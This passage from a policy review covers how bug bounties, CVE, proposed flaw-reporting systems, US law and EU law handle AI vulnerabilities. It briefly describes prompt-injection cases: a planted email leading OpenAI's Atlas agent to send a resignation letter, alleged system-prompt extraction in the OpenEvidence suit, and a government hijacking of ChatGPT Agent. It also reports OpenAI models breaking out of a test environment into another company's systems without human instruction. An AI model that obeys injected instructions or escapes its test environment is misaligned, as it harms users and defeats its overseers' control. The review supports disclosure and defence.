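Among the policies that do mention AI, acceptance depends heavily on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 9 |
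| Authorisation failures | 8 | 8 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 10 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 7 |

These numbers are small, and the three policies that accept jailbreaks are out of 11, not 264. Still, much like OpenAI, vendors accept flaws that expose data or their own intellectual property and mostly reject complaints about what a model says. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to fully mitigate. Meta cited problems that nobody can consistently reproduce.

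Some vendors exclude jailbreaks from one programme and accept them in another, and at least one bounty programme focuses on universal jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues also found 33 bounty programmes with public information about rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid for AI vulnerabilities on the same scale as for ordinary ones, nine generally paid more and four paid less. This is decent support for Musser and colleagues, since most of these companies added AI flaws to an existing programme without creating a separate pay scale.

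The CVE list is also mostly about conventional flaws. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. The agents classed roughly 2,000 of them (1.57 percent) as relevant to AI. About two thirds of these were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain. The other 670 or so (0.52 percent of all the CVEs) involved adversarial attacks on AI.

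The exact figures may be unreliable because the category is so small. If the agents had wrongly labelled just half a percent of all entries as adversarial, they would have added about 640 false ones. The list also can't show how common AI flaws are, because it omits jailbreaks that vendors refuse to number. But the growth in adversarial entries from 2024 suggests that the system can record more AI flaws than the single example Musser and colleagues knew of in 2022.

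### Reporting more than vulnerabilities

Cattell and colleagues think existing coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) processes need substantial changes to handle machine learning. They propose that people report flaws, which they define as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This definition covers bias as well as security problems.

One of their reasons is that everyone expects models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly worthless, and even thousands of missed emails may be fixable with some new training data. But a simple recipe for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. When someone reports bias, they may have collected an unrepresentative set of errors, or the vendor may dismiss a real pattern by claiming that the model is performing within normal limits, and outsiders often can't tell who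 is right.

Their proposed system, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, would therefore require developers to document what a model is for, so that reports can be judged against that purpose. An independent panel would settle disputes, and the scope could expand to cover common uses the developer hadn't planned for. They also propose a catalogue of flaws, modelled on CVE. Much of the design comes from the existing disclosure system, but the proposal goes further than Musser and colleagues, who saw no need for a separate set of processes.

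*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel (2025), summarises a proposal by 34 authors that deals more directly with the jailbreak that affects four companies. Researchers would fill in a standard report, including how often the bad output appears, and send it to a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would pass it to every affected developer and, after a delay, to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle requests for more time. Individual vendors would no longer make the secrecy decision, but the centre would still have to decide how long to wait when no fix is coming.

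FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, is an attempt to build part of this. Reporters say whether a flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and their answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory. Reporters can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems. Three allowed anonymous reports, eight coordinated with other organisations and nine provided for public disclosure. The number of fields ranged from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on MITRE's. Few gave any guidance on reporting child sexual abuse material. Reporters are usually asked for evidence, but possessing or submitting this material may be a crime. FLARE-AI does not take these reports and directs reporters to the appropriate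 authorities instead.

The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and had security researchers use prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. This is useful evidence about what makes the forms frustrating, but it doesn't show that a shared form leads to more reports or faster fixes, which the authors leave to future research. The people consulted were mostly from North America and Europe, and the authors were testing their own design.

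FLARE-AI has a broad scope but stays close to the existing disclosure system. It defines a flaw essentially as CERT defines a vulnerability, but widens "security policy" to include safety and other undesirable effects. CERT and MITRE helped develop it, and two of its authors work at CERT. Its reports are designed to be compatible with CVE and with CERT's system for coordinating flaws that affect several vendors. The dispute with NVIDIA and OpenAI is therefore mostly about what the existing institutions should handle, and less about whether to use them.

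### Capacity

Those institutions have had a difficult 2026, mainly because AI tools are finding so many bugs in ordinary software. In the spring, the vulnerability analyst Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 new CVEs for the year, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By November, Abdullahi reported, the count was well above that forecast. Participants at a forum in July complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated findings, and said that the workload was hard to sustain, according to notes published by the CVE Program (2026). Gamblin objected to the alarm because CVE exists to name vulnerabilities and only a small share of them need urgent action. That is a fair point about risk, but someone still has to check each report, and reports about AI flaws would often go to the same people. The forum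 reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* acknowledges that leading AI companies may find vulnerabilities on a scale that existing processes "were not designed to absorb". Under the six-month trial, these companies could assign CVE identifiers to flaws they find in other organisations' software, provided that a human validates each finding. If the supplier is itself a numbering authority, they would have to let it assign the identifier. They would have to give other suppliers 72 hours to arrange one first.

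## Is existing law enough, and what have governments done?

Musser and colleagues want existing cybersecurity law to cover AI vulnerabilities, but they admit that US cybersecurity law is unsettled. Federal statutes and executive orders impose security duties on certain sectors and kinds of data, such as health records, financial information, critical infrastructure and software the government buys. State rules overlap with these, but most companies have no clear statutory duty to keep their systems secure.

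People harmed by poor security can sue for negligence, a defective product or breach of contract, but judges almost never reach the question of whether the security was good enough. The company may have owed the victim no duty of care, or its contract may disclaim any warranty. Negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial losses. In federal court, a plaintiff must also show a concrete injury, which is hard if stolen data hasn't yet been misused. A company harmed by an attack on an AI product would face the same obstacles, so applying this law to AI doesn't settle who pays when a model fails.

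### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is the nearest thing to a general security regulator. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause them substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has brought scores of cases against companies that failed to protect consumer data, and it claims that a lack of "reasonable" security can be unfair.

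Musser and colleagues think the bans on unfair and deceptive practices could both apply to AI. A company might act unfairly by deploying a model with weaknesses that all machine learning models share, since it could have anticipated them. It might act deceptively by advertising a model with such weaknesses as robust. Musser and colleagues knew of no case that made the unfairness argument.

The unfairness argument has the weaker legal basis. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), one federal appeals court effectively held that the FTC's authority covers cybersecurity. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another only assumed this, and threw out the FTC's order for being too vague about what the company had to do. That problem could be worse for AI, where even specialists disagree about which defences are adequate. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before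 an agency issues rules on "major questions" affecting much of the economy. The case was about rules, but Musser and colleagues warn that its logic may also apply when an agency brings enforcement actions without first issuing rules.

Deception cases avoid most of these doubts, and the FTC has since brought one close to the kind the 2023 report describes. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that a photo or video could not fool its system. The complaint also covered claims that the software was free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision settled, and the final order of January 2025 bars it from making such claims without proper testing.

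The case shows that the FTC can act on claims about robustness under existing law. But a settlement sets no precedent in court, and the FTC punished the company for its advertising rather than for the weakness itself. This kind of case therefore poses little risk to a company that promises nothing about robustness, or to one like OpenAI, which says that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

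### Is tricking a model hacking?

The main federal anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and two of its provisions matter most here. The first makes it illegal to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. This provision covers practically any computer connected to the internet.

Suppose a customer pays for an image recognition service and sends it 100,000 pictures to train a copy on its outputs. The customer was allowed to use the service, and the service answered every query. The terms of use may forbid copying, but it isn't obvious that the customer has accessed anything without authorisation.

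Courts used to disagree about whether breaking such terms was enough. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) counted four federal appeals courts that treated access for an improper purpose as a violation and three that did not. They predicted that the Supreme Court would side with the three in *Van Buren v. United States*, and in 2021 it did. Van Buren was a police officer who had taken money to search a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to the information, whatever his reason for looking it up. It did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

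The second provision, which doesn't depend on access, makes it illegal to knowingly transmit a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally cause damage to a computer without authorisation. Damage here covers any harm to the integrity or availability of a system, a program or data.

Siva Kumar and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack against both provisions. They assumed that the attacker was a legitimate customer and that the terms of use resembled Google's. These are their answers on the narrow reading of access:

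| Attack | Unauthorised access? | Damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (adversarial examples) | No | No |
| Model inversion (recovering private training data) | No | No |
| Membership inference | No | No |
| Model stealing | No | No |
| Reprogramming a model for another task | No | Yes |
| Data poisoning | No | Yes |
| Tampering with the supply chain | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting bugs in the underlying software | Yes | Yes |

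The CFAA applies most clearly to attacks on the ordinary software around a model, where AI vulnerabilities are also most like software vulnerabilities. It probably doesn't cover four attacks in which the attacker only sends queries and studies the answers.

The damage column is less certain than it looks. In a reprogramming attack, specially designed queries make a model do a different job. Researchers got an image classifier to count squares, and a spammer might use the same trick to solve the picture puzzles that keep bots out of websites. Siva Kumar and colleagues think reprogramming impairs the system's integrity but an adversarial example doesn't. Yet neither attack alters the model, and both make it produce answers its owner didn't intend. Security specialists would call both a loss of integrity, and a court that borrowed their definition might find damage in both. Damage is easier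 to find in a poisoning attack because poisoning changes what the model learns.

Prompt injection isn't on the 2020 list. In OpenAI's test of its Atlas browser, a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter in the user's name. A real attacker who did this would not have logged in to the user's computer, so unauthorised access would be hard to prove. They would have transmitted information, but lawyers could disagree about whether an unwanted resignation letter impairs the integrity of a system.

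### The stop sign

Musser and colleagues don't think these gaps call for a new crime, and they use the altered stop sign as an example. Someone who puts tape on a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it hasn't gained unauthorised access to the car's computer, so a prosecutor might struggle to bring a CFAA case. But if bystanders were hurt, prosecuting the person for something like endangerment probably wouldn't be very hard. Where an attack causes financial loss, wire fraud charges could often apply, since that law is broader than the CFAA.

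This argument is persuasive for attacks that end in injury or theft, but weaker for privacy. Someone might use membership inference to find out that a neighbour's record was in the training data of a model for cancer patients, without physically hurting anyone or taking any money. By Siva Kumar and colleagues' reasoning, the CFAA probably wouldn't apply either. Congress could make this an offence, but the new law might also catch a researcher who ran the same queries to warn the hospital. Musser and colleagues had this sort of overbreadth in mind when they advised leaving the law alone and seeing how the issues play out in court.

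### Waiting for the courts

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service that answers medical questions, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. The case seemed the most likely to test whether existing law is enough. It concerned OpenEvidence's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injection attacks to extract trade secrets and build a copycat product. It sued under the CFAA and under copyright, contract and trade secrets law. Lawyers and law professors found the trade secrets claim the most interesting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025).

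In its motion to dismiss, Pathway (2025) argued that the CFAA does not apply to public websites. It also argued, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, that prompt injection through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. If that is right, a company that wants to keep its system prompt secret has to build a model that won't reveal it.

OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025, before any final judgment, after Doximity, another competitor it was suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). About a week after dropping the case, it settled a third suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). The Doximity case also ended in a settlement (Hughes,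 *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

Even a judgment might not have settled the main question, whether the prompts were illegal. If Pathway had got in with someone else's credentials, a court could have found unauthorised access on that basis alone.

The most useful appeals court ruling so far is about AI agents, not attacks on models. Amazon sued Perplexity because the assistant in Perplexity's browser shopped on Amazon for customers without identifying itself as AI. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that access means "entering a computer system itself" and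 that the customer, not Perplexity, had done so. It lifted an injunction against Perplexity because Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA.

The decision is preliminary and depends heavily on those facts. The court said that an agent with more autonomy, or one that contacted the website directly, might lead to a different result, and it left contract and tort claims open. The decision also doesn't settle who accesses a website when an attacker hijacks the agent and makes it do something the customer never asked for. The day before the ruling, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish discussed in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) how OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any direct human instruction. It is unclear whether a company is liable under the CFAA when its agent does this.

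There is little case law on model extraction either. A common form is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* found no published decision that directly addresses it. Its closest comparison is a case about Compulife, whose database of insurance quotes was open to anyone. The court thought that looking up quotes by hand was unlikely ever to be improper, but that it might well be improper to use a bot to collect more quotes than any person could. A court could apply the same reasoning to millions of automated queries to a chatbot.

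In April 2026, Representative Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, aimed at foreign entities that extract the capabilities of closed American models. The bill would require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and it would allow sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*), but it was still pending in July. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supported the bill's aim but wanted changes so that it wouldn't discourage legitimate research.

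Sanctioning foreign companies is some way from creating the general crime of "AI hacking" that Musser and colleagues warned against, so governments have mostly acted in line with Recommendation 3.2. But the courts may take much longer to clarify the law than it seemed in 2023. Companies sue to protect their business, and they will often settle before a judge has made a ruling that could guide the rest of the industry.

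### What protects researchers?

The Justice Department announced a policy in May 2022 that federal prosecutors should decline CFAA cases where the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The policy helps, but the department can change it without Congress. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop private companies from suing under the CFAA. The policy is about testing for security flaws, so someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous medical advice can't be sure that it applies.

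A company can remove much of the legal risk by authorising the research in its disclosure policy. But many vendors exclude jailbreaks from these policies, so researchers who study jailbreaks may not be covered. Copyright law is also a concern, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical protections on software. In its October 2024 review, the US Copyright Office rejected an exemption for research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI, largely because it found that the researchers' problems came from vendors' terms and control of accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change.

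Siva Kumar and colleagues hoped that a narrow reading of the CFAA would improve security. They thought that strict terms of service mainly deter honest researchers, because criminals ignore the terms, and that companies have more reason to build real defences when they can't rely on those terms. *Van Buren* narrowed the criminal law largely as they wanted, but it didn't stop companies from closing researchers' accounts or suing them for breach of contract.

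### Guidance, testing and information sharing

Recommendation 3.1 was for agencies to explain how AI security fits within their powers and to set minimum standards. A 2019 executive order had already required agencies to document their authority over AI, but many didn't respond or gave very superficial answers. Musser and colleagues thought agency guidance was generally vague. They saw a possible exception in the highway safety agency's 2022 document on car cybersecurity, though it mentions machine learning only once and never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

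The guidance is now much better. In March 2025, NIST published a detailed catalogue of attacks on machine learning, including prompt injection, and the known ways to mitigate them. That August it began adapting its standard list of security controls, which federal agencies already use, to AI systems. This is almost exactly what Musser and colleagues meant by extending existing processes. CISA and its partners issued advice in May 2025 on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. All of this is voluntary for private companies, however, and the agencies have not set a general minimum that companies must meet.

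The US government has made progress on testing, the subject of Recommendation 4.3. NIST has released Dioptra, free software for measuring how well a model withstands attacks. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models, and in September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

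That same month, OpenAI described what the centre had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Government testers combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with a hijacking attack on the model. This worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This is some of the best evidence for Musser and colleagues' position, because a team that knew only software security or only machine learning would probably have missed the combined attack. But OpenAI had invited the testers, and a company with something to hide could decline to be tested.

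Governments have moved more slowly on information sharing. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for companies that voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, modelled on the bodies that banks and power companies use to exchange warnings about attacks. Such a center would be close to the trusted forum that workshop participants wanted in 2022, but the plan only recommended creating it.

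### The European Union

The EU legislated directly with its AI Act, which passed in 2024. In 2023, Musser and colleagues thought the draft's security requirements were very general, and the final text is only a little more specific. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The draft named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and the final text adds tampering with pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality. Measures against these need only be "appropriate", so technical standards will have to supply most of the detail.

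Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of new general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to conduct adversarial testing, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

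The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to Musser and colleagues' approach, because it applies to nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU and treats AI as one more kind of product. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy, which will be a change for the many AI companies with no public reporting channel.

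From that date, manufacturers may not put products on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to a risk assessment. This requirement may fit AI badly. It is reasonable for a missing bounds check, but its meaning is less clear for an AI browser that attackers can hijack through prompt injection. Regulators will have to decide whether mitigation is enough. The law also generally doesn't cover software that runs only as an online service, unless a product depends on it, so much of the chatbot market may fall outside it.

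The two laws overlap. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. Even with a law specifically for AI, the EU relies on general cybersecurity law for much of AI security.

### Bills in Congress

Several US bills would turn parts of the CSET report into law. H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, is the closest to the report's recommendations. It would have NIST, in consultation with CISA, set up a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws, with common definitions and a national database (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). A substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026) separates security flaws from safety flaws and lists terms to be defined, ranging from "vulnerabilities" to "catastrophes".

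This is broader than CVE, and it suggests that some legislators have accepted the argument for reporting flaws as well as vulnerabilities. It also differs from a 2024 bill that, according to Senator Mark Warner's office, would have required NIST and CISA to update the National Vulnerability Database and the CVE programme for AI, as ExecutiveGov reported. That bill was closer to Musser and colleagues' preference for using what already exists. In July, Warner introduced a new bill on tracking AI incidents and risks, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*.

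Workshop participants said that companies prefer not to look for flaws that might embarrass them, and a voluntary database wouldn't solve that problem. It would also give more work to NIST, which no longer adds details to every entry in its existing database.

Other bills would make reporting mandatory. A House Republican introduced one in June that would require developers of advanced AI to report serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). California already has a narrower requirement. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

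The most ambitious proposals concern the most capable models, known as frontier models. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors from both parties on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. By early December it was one of three major frontier AI proposals, along with the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
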